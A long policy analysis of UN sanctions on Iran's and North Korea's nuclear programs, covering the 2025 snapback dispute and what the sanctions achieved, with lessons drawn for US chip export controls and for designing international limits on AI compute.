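| October 18, 2025 | Resolution 2231 itself, and the Council's work on Iran's nuclear program |

Under Resolution 2231, the earlier resolutions would lapse as soon as the IAEA reported that Iran had taken the agreed steps, such as removing centrifuges (full text in United Nations, *Security Council, Adopting Resolution 2231 (2015), Endorses Joint Comprehensive Agreement*, 2015). They lapsed in 2016. The Council did not have to vote again, so no permanent member could delay the relief after Iran had done its part.

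The best argument for giving sanctions an end date comes from Iraq. The Council imposed a trade embargo on Iraq in August 1990 with no end date, and the United States and the United Kingdom could veto any resolution to lift it. The embargo lasted until May 2003, although France and Russia had wanted to ease it for years. Iraq's government had little reason to believe cooperating with inspectors would end the sanctions. From 2000 the Council put time limits on several new sanctions regimes, beginning with a 12-month arms embargo on Ethiopia and Eritrea.

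The drawback of a fixed expiry date is that restrictions end regardless of what the target has done. Iran had been exceeding the agreement's nuclear limits since July 2019, according to the Congressional Research Service, but the arms restrictions still ended in October 2020. Iran could answer that the United States had left the agreement first. The snapback was also due to lapse in October 2025, although the agreement limited Iran's stock of enriched uranium until 2031. For more than five years, Iran could have broken that limit without facing the automatic penalty.

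### The dates of 2020 and 2023

The United States tried to stop the first expiry by asking the Council on August 14, 2020, to extend the arms embargo indefinitely. Only the Dominican Republic voted with it. Russia and China voted against, and the other 11 members abstained.

Six days later the United States invoked the snapback, which only a participant in the nuclear agreement may do. It argued that it still counted as one because paragraph 10 of resolution 2231 names the United States. The other participants replied that it had given up that status in May 2018, when President Trump announced that it would no longer take part. The president of the Council, then Indonesia's ambassador, declined to act on the American notice because most members considered it invalid.

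On September 19 the United States announced that the sanctions were back, but almost nobody agreed. Secretary-General Guterres wrote that he could not proceed while the matter was uncertain, and the Biden administration withdrew the American claim in February 2021. The argument from paragraph 10 was a respectable reading of the text, but it was hard to reconcile with Trump's own announcement.

The arms restrictions ended on schedule that October. The European Union kept its own arms embargo, and the United States threatened to penalize anyone who sold Iran weapons, so the expiry mainly helped countries that were willing to defy Washington. In 2022 Iran supplied attack drones that Russia used in Ukraine. Western governments could no longer call this a breach of the arms restrictions, so they argued that the drones fell under the missile restrictions, which remained in force for another year.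 Russia and Iran denied it.

When the missile restrictions ended in October 2023, Russia announced that missile-related trade with Iran no longer needed the Council's approval. The nuclear agreement called for the European Union and the United Kingdom to lift many of their own nuclear and missile sanctions on the same date, but they kept them, citing Iran's violations. Their decision made it easier for Iran to say later that the Europeans had broken the agreement too.

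### How the snapback works

Paragraphs 11 to 13 of resolution 2231 set out the procedure:

1. A state that takes part in the nuclear agreement notifies the Council of what it "believes constitutes significant non-performance" of the agreement.
2. The Council has 30 days to vote on a resolution that would keep the sanctions lifted. If no member has proposed one within ten days, the Council's president must do so.
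3. Like any substantive resolution, it needs nine votes and no veto.
4. If the Council has not adopted it when the 30 days end, at midnight Greenwich Mean Time, the six earlier resolutions apply again. The state that gave the notice can prevent this by reporting that the problem has been resolved.

Normally, the Security Council has to vote to impose sanctions, and any permanent member can veto them. Under the snapback, sanctions on Iran would return unless the Council voted to keep them lifted. If Russia had vetoed that resolution, it would only have helped to bring the sanctions back. Sedehi, in *UN Sanctions on Iran*, calls this a "reverse veto". In principle, France could have restored the sanctions alone, by giving notice and then vetoing the resolution to keep them lifted.

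Russia and China accepted this in 2015 because the United States would not have agreed to lift the sanctions if it needed their votes to restore them. In return, they got a ten-year limit on the snapback as well, and a declaration in paragraph 27 that the agreement sets no precedent for any other state. The declaration would not prevent the Council from using the same procedure again, but a government opposed to this could quote it.

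The snapback also can't be adjusted to the seriousness of a violation, because it restores all six resolutions or none. A participant that found a minor violation had to choose between complaining and restoring all the sanctions. Paragraph 13 notes Iran's warning that it would then stop keeping its own commitments, so using the snapback would probably end the agreement. To protect businesses, the resolution exempts contracts signed before the sanctions return, but only if carrying them out is consistent with both the nuclear agreement and the restored resolutions, so a company halfway through a forbidden delivery would still have to stop.

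### Thirty days in 2025

France, Germany and the United Kingdom gave notice under the snapback procedure on August 28, 2025. They could not wait much longer, because the procedure takes 30 days and their right to use it would expire on October 18. Russia was also due to take over the Council's presidency on October 1. The three governments had offered to postpone the deadline if Iran let inspectors return, accounted for its enriched uranium and resumed talks with the United States.

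On September 9, Iran and the IAEA agreed in Cairo on arrangements for inspections, but the Europeans did not consider this enough. Ten days later the Council voted on the resolution to keep the sanctions lifted, which South Korea had proposed because the procedure required the Council's president to do so. According to the United Nations, Algeria, China, Pakistan and Russia voted for it, nine members voted against, and Guyana and South Korea abstained. The resolution fell five votes short, so it failed without a veto.

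Russia and China then proposed extending resolution 2231 by six months, to April 18, 2026. Security Council Report's *Vote on a Draft Resolution to Delay the "Snapback" of UN Sanctions* (2025) explains that this would have postponed the return of the sanctions. Pakistan argued that diplomats needed more time. Their draft resolution also failed on September 26, again with nine votes against and two abstentions. The sanctions returned at 8 p.m. in New York on September 27, which was already September 28 in London, so governments and lawyers give two different dates for their return.

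The mechanism worked as its designers intended, since Russia and China could not block the return of the sanctions. Daily Sabah's *UN Security Council keeps Iran sanctions, leaves room for delay* quotes the American ambassador, Dorothy Shea, saying that their return "does not preclude later removal through diplomacy". That is true, but the restored sanctions have no end date, and removing them will take a new resolution, which the United States, France or the United Kingdom could veto.

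### The argument over the notice

China, Russia and Iran say the sanctions never came back because the European notice was invalid. If they are right, resolution 2231 expired on October 18, 2025, and the matter left the Council's agenda. If the notice was valid, paragraph 9 of the resolution cancels that expiry. Sedehi sorts the case against the notice into three arguments.

The argument about procedure is the strongest. Under paragraph 36 of the nuclear agreement, a complaint goes to a Joint Commission of the participants for 15 days, then to foreign ministers and an advisory board, which have 15 days each, and finally back to the commission for five. The complaining state may go to the Council only after these steps. The Europeans had started this process in January 2020, but the participants never completed it. Sedehi points out that the Europeans had once made the same argument against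 Iran, saying it could not reduce its commitments without going through these steps.

By August 28, 2025, it was too late to start again. Even if the ministers and the advisory board had worked at the same time, the steps would have taken 35 days. The Council's 30 days would then have extended the process to November 1, two weeks after the snapback expired. The Europeans were partly responsible for the shortage of time, since they could have begun earlier in the summer.

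The other two arguments concern the Europeans' conduct. Iran's foreign minister told the Council that they had acted in bad faith by ignoring the Cairo arrangement and a deal he said he had reached with his French counterpart. The three countries also argue that the Europeans could not claim rights under the agreement because they had failed to deliver the trade it promised Iran and had added sanctions of their own. Lawyers call this argument the "clean hands" doctrine. The International Court of Justice has repeatedly refused to dismiss cases on this ground at an early stage, though it has left open whether it might matter later in a case.

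The European and American reply relies on the text of resolution 2231. Paragraph 11 requires a participant only to notify the Council of what it "believes" to be a serious violation, not to finish the agreement's complaint procedure first. In paragraph 10, the Council only "encourages" participants to use that procedure. The Europeans could also point to Iran's 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 percent, when the agreement allowed 300 kilograms enriched to 3.67 percent. Unlike the United States in 2020, they had never left the agreement.

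The European reading is better, because the Council used a binding verb for the 30-day procedure and a weak one for the earlier steps. Still, the nuclear agreement, which is annexed to the resolution, treats those steps as the way to reach the Council, and a court could reasonably give that more weight than the Europeans do. No court has automatic authority to settle the matter. The UN General Assembly could ask the International Court of Justice for an advisory opinion, but it would not be binding.

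The UN Secretariat has in practice sided with the Europeans by treating the sanctions as reapplied and putting the Iran committee's website and sanctions list back online. Russia complained in a letter that the Secretariat had no right to take sides and asked it to remove the announcement from the website. In 2020, when nearly the whole Council opposed the American notice, Guterres had taken no action.

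### A committee without a chair

The 1737 Committee needs consensus even to adopt a meeting agenda, so China and Russia, which say the committee no longer exists, can keep it from working by objecting. The Citizen's *UN faces contentious Iran nuclear vote ahead of General Assembly* notes that the committee, unlike its panel of experts, has no fixed term. A veto cannot abolish it, but it has been unable to do most of its work.

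The committee held no meetings in its first five and a half months, according to Security Council Report's *Briefing on the 1737 Sanctions Committee* (2026). It received nine requests to release frozen assets and objected to none of them. Each time, China and Russia sent a letter saying they did not recognize the committee. They could accept the requests without giving up this position because, in their view, the assets should never have been frozen.

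In March 2026 the United States held the Council's presidency and tried to present the committee's overdue report. China and Russia blocked both the report and the Council's schedule for the month. The United States called the meeting anyway, and Russia demanded a vote on the agenda. The veto does not apply to procedural votes, so the agenda passed by 11 votes to two, with Pakistan and Somalia abstaining. Members could then discuss the sanctions, but without the report.

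The following month, China and Russia opposed an American request to update entries on the sanctions list and rejected the Secretariat's candidates for the panel, according to Security Council Report's *June 2026 Monthly Forecast* (2026). In June the Council again voted 11 to two to hold a meeting on the committee. Liberia suggested that the Secretariat report on the sanctions until the members settled their dispute, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Warned Iran Nuclear Stalemate Is Creating Oversight Vacuum*. This would have given the Council at least some information, but Russia already regarded the Secretariat's position as unlawful and was therefore unlikely to trust the Secretariat's reports.

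The dispute also disrupted committees unrelated to Iran. Council members choose the chairs of all their committees as a package, so when they could not agree on who should lead the one on Iran, none of the committees had an agreed chair for 2026. Massoud (2026), in *Iran sanctions dispute paralyses UN Security Council in record eight-month deadlock*, reports that in August the ten elected members and five incoming ones called this the longest delay in the Council's history. Each month's president had been handling urgent business in the meantime. An analyst at the International Crisis Group, a research organization, told Massoud that Russia, with China's implicit support, was retaliating for the snapback.

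After Russia and China vetoed the renewal of the Iran panel in September, the United Kingdom's ambassador told the General Assembly that the sanctions remained "fully in force" and binding on every member, according to *UK Says UN Sanctions on Iran Remain in Force* (2026). The National's *US pushes for new UN multilateral body to monitor Iran sanctions* (2026) reports that the United States began to push for a new multilateral body to monitor them. The Associated Press' *Russia and China veto US proposal for UN experts to keep monitoring* (2026) mentions the possibility of a team like the one that now monitors North Korea.

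Two groups of states therefore disagree about whether the restored resolutions are in force. An editorial by VOA, the American government's broadcaster, accuses Russia of repeatedly acquiring ballistic missiles from Iran and of sending Iran attack helicopters in January 2026. Both would be violations if the resolutions are in force, but lawful trade on Russia's reading. No UN body can settle which reading is correct.

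Other governments have to choose a side or quietly avoid the question. In June, Bahrain and the United Arab Emirates joined six Western states in calling on all UN members to apply the sanctions, according to Arab News' *Arab, Western powers sound alarm over Iran nuclear stockpile* (2026). The Emirates' support matters because many of Iran's imports pass through Dubai. But Iran had fired missiles at both Gulf countries that year, so they may not be typical of other governments. Sedehi expects that many states will use the legal dispute as a reason not to apply the sanctions.

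In September 2025 Behnam Ben Taleblu, an Iran specialist at an American think tank, told RFE/RL (2025) that he would judge the snapback by whether governments recreated a panel of experts. The snapback failed that test, but it restored a legal duty that most Council members recognize, and the European Union and the United Kingdom reimposed their own sanctions within days.

### What happens if the Council does nothing

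A Council that can't agree usually does nothing, so it matters a great deal what the rules prescribe in that case. The Council has used four designs for Iran and North Korea:

| Design | Example | If the Council adopts nothing | What one permanent member can block |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open-ended sanctions | North Korea since 2006, Iran since September 2025 | Sanctions continue unchanged | Lifting, easing or tightening them |
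| Yearly mandate | The panels of experts | The panel closes | Its renewal |
| Expiry date | Iran's arms and missile restrictions | The restriction ends | An extension |
| Snapback | Resolution 2231, once a participant has given notice | The old sanctions return after 30 days | Keeping them lifted |

Russia could end the North Korea panel with one vote, but it cannot end the sanctions on North Korea because the United States would veto their removal. This explains why Russia asked in March 2024 for a one-year expiry date on the sanctions.

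### Choosing defaults for AI limits

There is no AI precedent, so any comparison has to rest on how open-ended and expiring sanctions worked for Iran and North Korea. AI limits would also have a problem of their own, because a fixed training threshold gets weaker as algorithms improve. Neither an open-ended rule nor an expiry date would tighten the limit, since the first would keep the old threshold and the second would remove it.

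A resolution could lower the threshold on a built-in schedule, but the schedule might be badly wrong after a few years. Suppose the threshold starts at 10²⁴ FLOP and falls threefold each year. After five years it would be about 4 × 10²¹. If the computation needed for a given ability halved every 14 months, the slow end of Epoch AI's range, the threshold would be about 12 times too strict. If it halved every five months, the fast end, the threshold would be about 17 times too loose. Any permanent member of the Security Council could then veto a correction.

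It would be better for a technical body to propose a new threshold each year, which would take effect unless the Council rejected it. Iran's procurement channel used this rule. Any permanent member could then protect the new threshold by vetoing a resolution to reject it. The technical body would have a lot of power, so governments would fight over its membership instead. Limiting how far the threshold could move in one year, say to a factor of five in either direction, would make the arrangement easier for governments to accept.

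The state with the 20,000 chips would also need a reason to give them up. If its sanctions were open-ended, the United States or China could veto lifting them even after it had complied. If they had a fixed end date, it could hide its chips, wait, and then buy newer ones. The Council could avoid both problems with the kind of rule that ended the sanctions on Iran in 2016. It would decide in advance that the sanctions would end, without another vote, when inspectors reported that the chips had left the country or were under monitoring.

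A snapback would make the United States and China more willing to offer such terms, but the Iranian version is too slow to stop a training run that takes a month. An AI version could suspend chip deliveries and rented computing on the day of the notice, and leave the 30 days to decide on asset freezes and other measures. It could also restore sanctions in stages, so that a late declaration would carry a lighter penalty than a secret data center.

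Even an instant snapback could not take back chips that the state had imported while the sanctions were lifted, just as the restored resolutions did not remove any of Iran's enriched uranium. The first relief should therefore be something other countries can withdraw, such as access to monitored chips in a foreign data center. Permission to import chips could follow after a few years of good conduct.

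A snapback that is too easy to use would make sanctions relief less attractive. If the United States or China could restore the sanctions over an unrelated quarrel, few companies would invest in the state, and it would gain little by complying. Requiring a finding by the inspectors before any government gives notice would reduce that risk and leave less room for a dispute like the one over Iran. The resolution should name the governments that may give notice, say whether they lose that right by leaving the agreement or breaking it, and list every step they must complete first. The right should last as long as the limits it protects, so that no government has to use it early for fear of losing it.

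Clearer drafting would have deprived Russia and China of their best legal argument in 2025, but it would not have made them enforce sanctions they opposed. If the United States restored sanctions on the example program against China's wishes, Huawei could keep selling to it, and China could stop the sanctions committee from recording the sales.

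## What the sanctions did to the two weapons programs

North Korea has assembled around 60 nuclear warheads since the Council first imposed sanctions on it, and Iran has assembled none. That comparison is a poor measure of the sanctions' effects, which can take several forms. Sanctions can prevent a program from getting a part, or only make the part more expensive and slower to obtain. They can also persuade the government to change its plans, or deter other governments from starting similar programs.

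### Iran's centrifuges

When the Council adopted resolution 1737 in December 2006, Iran was running two groups of 164 centrifuges at a pilot plant. By late 2013 it had installed about 19,000, so the sanctions did not stop it from building them.

But nearly all of these were IR-1s, copies of the Dutch design that Abdul Qadeer Khan took to Pakistan. The IR-1 breaks often and enriches slowly. Iran's next main model, the IR-2m, enriches roughly five times as fast, but it needs high-strength carbon fiber and maraging steel, both on the NSG's list. Iran was testing an early version in 2008 but did not install the new model in its main plant until 2013, and had installed only about 1,000 by the end of that year. The Institute for Science and International Security attributed the slow start partly to trouble buying the two materials.

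If that is right, the sanctions kept Iran dependent on a poor centrifuge for about five years. The UN panel on Iran concluded in 2011 that the sanctions were slowing the program but had not changed the leadership's decision to enrich uranium. The delay was temporary. Iran announced that year that it had begun making its own carbon fiber, and by 2025 it had thousands of advanced centrifuges. The Congressional Research Service notes that American officials credited sanctions with slowing the program, even though Iran kept improving its ability to produce bomb material.

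### What brought Iran to the 2015 agreement

American intelligence agencies judged in 2007 that international scrutiny and pressure had led Iran to stop designing a weapon in the fall of 2003, before the Council had imposed any sanctions. Inspectors had recently visited Natanz, American troops had invaded Iraq, and a referral to the Council was still only a threat. This fits Biersteker and van Bergeijk's general finding, in *How and When Do Sanctions Work?*, that threatening sanctions works better than imposing them.

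Iran's leaders accepted limits on enrichment only after their oil income had fallen sharply. In 2012 the European Union banned Iranian oil, the United States began penalizing foreign banks that dealt with Iran's central bank, and SWIFT disconnected many Iranian banks. Iran's oil exports fell from about 2.5 million barrels a day in 2011 to about 1.1 million in 2013. Hassan Rouhani won the presidency in June 2013 after promising to seek relief from sanctions, and his government signed an interim nuclear deal that November.

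The UN imposed none of those measures. The Security Council contributed mainly by giving them legal and political cover. Resolution 1929 mentioned a possible link between Iran's energy revenue and its nuclear program, and European governments cited the resolution when they went further than it required.

The American government changed its position too. The Council had demanded since 2006 that Iran suspend all enrichment, but in secret talks in Oman, American officials signaled that they could accept a small enrichment program. The final agreement let Iran run 5,060 IR-1 centrifuges. In return, Iran removed about two-thirds of its installed centrifuges and gave up about 98 percent of its enriched uranium. Sanctions very probably helped persuade Iran to negotiate, but they did not get it to suspend all enrichment, as the Council had demanded.

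### After the American withdrawal

After May 2018, the United States put heavy economic pressure on Iran without the Council's support. American sanctions pushed Iran's oil exports below 500,000 barrels a day at times in 2019 and 2020, lower than in 2013. Iran responded by expanding its program. It exceeded the agreement's limits from July 2019, ended the agreement's extra inspections in February 2021, as the Congressional Research Service recounts, and began enriching uranium to 60 percent that April. Under the agreement, Iran would have needed about a year to enrich enough uranium for one bomb, but by 2024 American officials estimated that it would need only one or two weeks.

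The same kind of pressure may have failed the second time because the United States asked for much more. Its 12 demands included an end to all enrichment and a withdrawal from Syria. Biersteker and van Bergeijk find that targets are more likely to comply with narrow demands that leave them some room to maneuver. Iran also had little reason to trust a new offer, because it had just lost its sanctions relief while the IAEA was reporting that Iran had kept the agreement.

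The effect of the UN sanctions reimposed on Iran in September 2025 is almost impossible to judge, because Israel and the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites before the sanctions returned and again in 2026. The Congressional Research Service says it is unclear how far even the strikes set back enrichment.

### North Korea's tests and warheads

North Korea tested six nuclear devices between 2006 and 2017, and the Security Council imposed new sanctions after each one. The yields in the table are rough estimates from seismic readings. The Hiroshima bomb had a yield of about 15 kilotons.

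| Nuclear test | Yield in kilotons | Next sanctions resolution | Days between them |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2006 | Under 1 | 1718 | 5 |
| May 2009 | About 4 | 1874 | 18 |
| February 2013 | About 10 | 2094 | 23 |
| January 2016 | About 10 | 2270 | 56 |
| September 2016 | About 20 | 2321 | 82 |
| September 2017 | More than 100 | 2375 | 8 |

The negotiations took longer as the proposed measures became more costly for China, except after the last test, which was by far the largest.

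The early sanctions did not keep North Korea from building centrifuges. In November 2010 it showed Siegfried Hecker, a former director of the American weapons laboratory at Los Alamos, a hall with about 2,000 centrifuges, which it said were running. Workers had started fitting out the building in the spring of 2009. North Korea may have bought many of the materials before 2006, in which case the ban came too late for this case to show whether it could have blocked those purchases.

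Foreign electronics kept reaching North Korea after the machinery ban of 2017. Conflict Armament Research, a British group that traces weapons, examined the North Korean missile that struck Kharkiv in January 2024. It found more than 290 foreign components, most bearing the brands of American companies, and concluded that North Korea could not have assembled the missile before March 2023. The components were mostly cheap and small enough to fit in a parcel. They are much easier to smuggle than 2,500 AI servers, but their presence in the missile shows that a ban does little to stop small quantities.

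The best current estimate, from Kristensen and Korda (2026) in *World nuclear forces*, a chapter in the yearbook of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), is that North Korea had assembled about 60 warheads by January 2026 and had enough plutonium and highly enriched uranium for at least 90. SIPRI's estimate for January 2017 was 10 to 20 warheads. These figures imply an average increase of four to six warheads a year since shortly before the harshest sanctions began, though part of the increase may come from better information.

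South Korea's defense minister said in August that North Korea is typically estimated to have 80 to 120 nuclear weapons, a day after President Trump had said 57 (The Korea Times, *N. Korea typically estimated to have 80-120 nuclear weapons*, 2026). The minister then said he was citing a private research institute (Prokerala, *North Korea typically estimated to have 80-120 nuclear weapons*, 2026). Some of the disagreement may come from counting different things, since Trump's number is close to SIPRI's count of assembled warheads and SIPRI's figure for potential warheads falls within the minister's range.

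On December 2, a researcher at the Korea Institute for Defense Analyses said that the number of North Korea's usable warheads had risen considerably. He believed the program had moved from prototypes to a first small production run in the five years after the ruling party's congress of January 2021, according to the Korean-language article *North's Operational Nuclear Warheads Increase Considerably* (Bae, 2026). If he is right, North Korea took this step when every sanctions resolution was already in force.

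### North Korea's income

The sanctions of 2016 and 2017 had a much clearer effect on trade. North Korea's declared exports fell by more than 90 percent, from about $2.8 billion in 2016 to $240 million in 2018, according to KOTRA, South Korea's trade promotion agency. This drop came before the pandemic closed the border. Imports fell much less, to about $2.6 billion, so North Korea was buying over $2 billion more in goods than it officially sold. It must have covered the difference with reserves, credit or income not recorded in the trade figures.

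Cyber theft has since replaced much of the lost income. The MSMT's figure of at least $2.8 billion in cryptocurrency stolen over 21 months is about $1.6 billion a year. Adding the $450 million to $800 million that workers abroad earned in 2025 gives about $2.1 billion to $2.4 billion, or roughly three-quarters or more of what North Korea earned from exports in 2016. This total overstates what North Korea keeps, because the hackers lose part of what they steal to brokers and frozen accounts. But the export figure also includes money spent on production, such as mining coal.

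The trade bans did hurt North Korea, and the best evidence comes from the Hanoi summit in February 2019. North Korea offered to dismantle its main nuclear complex at Yongbyon if the United States agreed to lift five of the UN resolutions, all from 2016 and 2017. Kim Jong Un is unlikely to have made his best offer to lift measures that had no effect. The United States refused because North Korea would have kept its warheads and its other enrichment sites.

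This is more informative than what North Korea's government now says about the sanctions, because a government under sanctions would say they had failed whether or not they had. In October 2026, after 11 countries and the European Union promised to keep enforcing them, a spokesperson called them "futile", according to The Korea Times' *N. Korea slams multination statement backing anti-Pyongyang sanctions as 'strategic failure'* (2026).

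Kim announced a halt to nuclear and long-range missile tests in April 2018, four months after resolution 2397. He said North Korea no longer needed the tests because its weapons were finished. That may be the main reason, since it had recently tested a very powerful bomb and a missile that could reach the American mainland. He resumed long-range missile tests in 2022 but has not tested another nuclear device.

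### The wider record of sanctions

Two cases can't establish a success rate. The largest study of UN sanctions comes from the Targeted Sanctions Consortium, a group of more than 50 scholars and practitioners. According to the Graduate Institute in Geneva, which hosts the research, the consortium's database covers every UN targeted sanctions regime from 1991 to 2014. The researchers divided the 23 country regimes into 63 episodes because the Security Council often changes its measures and aims during a regime. They judged each episode on whether the sanctions coerced the target into changing its behavior, constrained what it could do, or signaled that it had broken a norm.

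Biersteker and van Bergeijk report that the sanctions were effective in 10 percent of cases when meant to coerce and in 27 percent when meant to constrain or signal. The samples are small. Even if all 63 episodes had involved coercion, 10 percent would be about six successes, so reclassifying two or three would change the rate substantially. Scholars also had to judge how much the sanctions had contributed to each outcome, which cannot be measured directly.

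Broader studies have produced both higher and lower rates. In *Sanctions Sometimes Succeed*, Hufbauer says he and his coauthors found success in a third of 224 episodes over the past century, most of which did not involve the UN. He admits their standards were tolerant. They scored the policy result and the sanctions' contribution from 1 to 4 each, then multiplied the two scores. A product of 9 or more counted as success, so a partial result with a substantial contribution from sanctions was enough.

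In 1997 the political scientist Robert Pape rechecked an earlier version of that list, with 115 cases. He counted a case as a success only if the target conceded most of what the sender had demanded and neither force nor some other cause explained the outcome better. He accepted five of the 40 supposed successes, which lowered the success rate from 35 percent to about 4 percent.

The 2015 agreement with Iran would probably pass Hufbauer's test and fail Pape's. Iran made large concessions under pressure, but it kept enriching uranium, which the Council had ordered it to stop. The sanctions on North Korea fail both tests as an attempt at coercion. Mutalov points out that they also had other aims, such as limiting North Korea's capabilities and supporting the norm against proliferation. It is less clear whether they achieved those aims.

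Biersteker and van Bergeijk also write that sanctions succeed almost half the time when trade between the sender and the target exceeds 10 percent of the target's economy. North Korea's trade with China was around a fifth of its economy in 2016, so by that measure alone sanctions seemed to have a fair chance. Nearly every other factor made success less likely. One-party states with a strong ideology are hard to coerce, and a government that thinks its survival is at stake will accept very high costs.

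Another problem was that the measures most likely to hurt North Korea came late, in the tenth and eleventh years of sanctions. About 40 percent of sanctions that change a target's behavior do so in the first year, and more than 60 percent of those that fail have lasted over three years, because targets learn to adjust.

### Other pressures at the same time

The World Economic Forum's *The UN has more sanctions in place than ever* (2016) quotes the Oxford scholar Adam Roberts, who says sanctions have had very few clear successes, "except sometimes in combination with other factors". In Iran, the Stuxnet computer worm, widely attributed to the United States and Israel, damaged around 1,000 centrifuges at Natanz in 2009 and 2010. Gunmen and bombers killed several nuclear scientists between 2010 and 2012. Resolution 1929 took effect in the middle of these attacks, so a slowdown in those years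 could have any of these causes.

Diplomacy also limited both programs at times. Mutalov notes that the 1994 deal between the United States and North Korea kept the plutonium complex at Yongbyon under constant IAEA supervision until the deal broke down. No UN sanctions were in force while the deal held. It did not stop North Korea from starting a secret enrichment program in the late 1990s.

Pakistan, which built a bomb without facing UN sanctions, had 140 to 150 warheads in January 2018, nearly 20 years after its first tests, by SIPRI's estimate. North Korea had about 60 at the same stage. The gap is consistent with sanctions having slowed North Korea down, but Pakistan also has an economy about ten times larger and had been enriching uranium for well over a decade before it tested. The gap therefore suggests an upper limit on what the sanctions could have achieved.

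South Africa's case is a reason to be cautious about crediting sanctions when a country gives up nuclear weapons. According to Mutalov, it was the only country on which the Council imposed restrictive measures over its nuclear ambitions during the Cold War, and it reportedly built six nuclear devices anyway. It later gave them up, but apartheid was ending and the Soviet and Cuban forces it had feared were leaving the region.

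### Success or failure?

A defender of the sanctions would start with Iran, which has the scientists, money and uranium to have built a bomb years ago but has not built one. Sanctions deprived it of materials for better centrifuges, and the Council's resolutions helped Western governments build the coalition that cut its oil sales. The agreement that followed increased the time Iran would need to produce enough material for a bomb from two or three months to about a year, and it held until the United States left. On North Korea, the defender can cite the fall in exports and Kim's request in Hanoi. If the arsenal has 60 warheads after nearly 20 years, it might have had many more with an extra $2.5 billion a year in export income.

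A critic would reply that the Council demanded an end to both programs and neither ended. North Korea went from a device that barely worked to a bomb many times more powerful than Hiroshima's and missiles that could carry it across the Pacific. Iran installed nearly 19,000 centrifuges under sanctions, and its opponents eventually bombed it because they did not trust sanctions to stop its program. Delay is useful only if someone uses the time, and the critic can say that governments mostly used it to negotiate more resolutions.

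The critic is right about coercion and mostly wrong about cost and delay. The evidence that sanctions slowed Iran's work on better centrifuges is fairly good, and the evidence that they cut North Korea's trade is very good. How much the lost trade slowed North Korea's weapons program is much less certain, because the government could protect the program and let the rest of the country bear the losses.

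The effect on other governments is the hardest to judge. No new country has tested a nuclear bomb since North Korea did in 2006, but few had tried in the decades before that either. The two cases could also encourage future proliferators to work faster and in greater secrecy. North Korea finished its weapons, and in August 2026 Trump said he would meet Kim later in the year, whereas Iran was bombed after stopping short of building a weapon.

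### What chip controls have done to China

The American export controls on AI chips are the closest evidence of how sanctions might affect AI programs. Unlike the UN sanctions, they come from one government and a few allies, and they target China, which has an enormous electronics industry. Analysts disagree about the results, partly because they look at different effects.

China has much less computing power than it wants. Epoch AI estimated that in 2025 it had about one-fifth as much as the United States in large AI clusters. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, said in 2024 that his company's problem was the chip ban, not money. In its December 2025 report on its V3.2 model, DeepSeek attributed the model's narrower knowledge of the world to using less computation for training than leading American developers. A month later Justin Lin, then a technical leader of Alibaba's Qwen models,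 put the chance that a Chinese company would overtake the top American ones within three to five years at 20 percent or less. These statements are useful evidence because companies seldom advertise their weaknesses, although complaining about a shortage can also be a way to ask for government support.

The effect on the models is smaller. Epoch AI calculated in January 2026 that Chinese models had trailed the best American ones by seven months on average since 2023. If the computation needed for a given ability falls by two-thirds each year, a developer with a fifth of the computation should need about a year and a half to catch up, because 3 to the power of 1.5 is about 5. The gap is less than half that. The calculation is crude, since a country doesn't use all its computing power on its best model. But it suggests that Chinese developers have made up for much of their shortage of chips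 by concentrating the ones they have, using them efficiently and learning from American work. OpenAI, for example, said in January 2025 that it had evidence that DeepSeek had trained on the outputs of its models.

The sharpest disagreement is about chipmaking. In May 2025 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, called the export controls a failure. He said they had cut Nvidia's share of the Chinese market from 95 percent to 50 percent in four years and had encouraged Chinese competitors. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, argued the opposite in December 2025. He estimated that Huawei's AI chips would provide about 5 percent as much total computing power as Nvidia's in 2025, falling to about 2 percent in 2027 because Nvidia was improving faster.

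Huang and McGuire can both be right, because Huang was describing who sells chips in China and McGuire how much computing power those chips provide. Huang's company loses sales because of the controls, so his opinion on whether they are wise deserves some suspicion, but his point about competitors is hard to dismiss. Chinese companies now have a strong reason to buy from Huawei even when its chips are worse. However, the Chinese government wanted its own chip industry long before 2022 and had been funding one on a large scale since 2014, so the controls sped up an existing policy.

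Estimates of Huawei's output also vary widely. Kessler's figure of at most 200,000 AI chips in 2025 was a quarter of what the research firm SemiAnalysis expected that September. Some of the difference comes from a single enforcement failure. Gregory Allen of CSIS reported in March 2025 that TSMC had made more than two million processors for Huawei's AI chips on orders from customers that turned out to be fronts. Huawei's best chip at the time used two processors, so two million were enough for about a million chips. Those chips would provide 800,000 H100-equivalents, 40 times the computing power of the example program.

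The controls on chipmaking machines have probably lasted better than those on chips. China still has no extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machine that can make chips commercially. Reuters reported in December 2025 that a team in Shenzhen, including former ASML engineers, had built a working prototype. The prototype had not yet produced usable chips, and people close to the project thought 2030 was a realistic date for doing so. This looks much like Iran's experience with carbon fiber, which it eventually learned to make because it could not buy it, but the optical system in an EUV machine is far harder to copy.

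Advance notice also weakened the controls. Biersteker and van Bergeijk warn that targets will stockpile if they expect sanctions. Chinese chipmakers did so while the Netherlands tightened its rules, and China accounted for 49 percent of ASML's machine sales in the first quarter of 2024.

The chip controls have delayed China's AI program by some months and made it more expensive. They have not persuaded China to limit the program, and American officials did not really expect them to. The same controls would probably hurt an outlier state without a domestic chip supplier like Huawei more, because it could not replace the chips at any price, though it would need far fewer of them.

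### Two different speeds

The UN sanctions took years to work, if they worked at all. The example program could finish a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP in about 58 days. The table shows how many such runs it could complete in sequence during some of the intervals from the nuclear and chip cases.

| Interval | Length | Runs of 10²⁶ FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Snapback procedure in resolution 2231 | 30 days | About half of one |
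| Delivery by the *Angara* to the UN panel's report on it | 177 days | 3 |
| First American chip rule to the rule that closed its main gap | 1 year | 6 |
| IAEA finding against Iran to the first sanctions | 15 months | 8 |
| First sanctions on Iran to the interim deal | 7 years | 44 |
| Resolution 1718 to resolution 2397 | 11 years | 70 |

The chips would wear out long before the seventieth run, so the last two rows are only illustrations. Still, even the fastest procedure in the table would use half the time in which the program could train one large model.

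Sanctions have more time to work before a training run than during it, because the state must first buy the chips, house them and connect the power. That preparation may not take long. The American company xAI said it built a data center with 100,000 Nvidia chips in Memphis in 122 days in 2024. xAI could order openly from the manufacturer, while a state that buys through front companies would probably need more than a year to collect 20,000 chips. The Council adopted resolution 1718 in five days, so it can act in time if its members already agree. The 15 months it needed for Iran would probably be too long.

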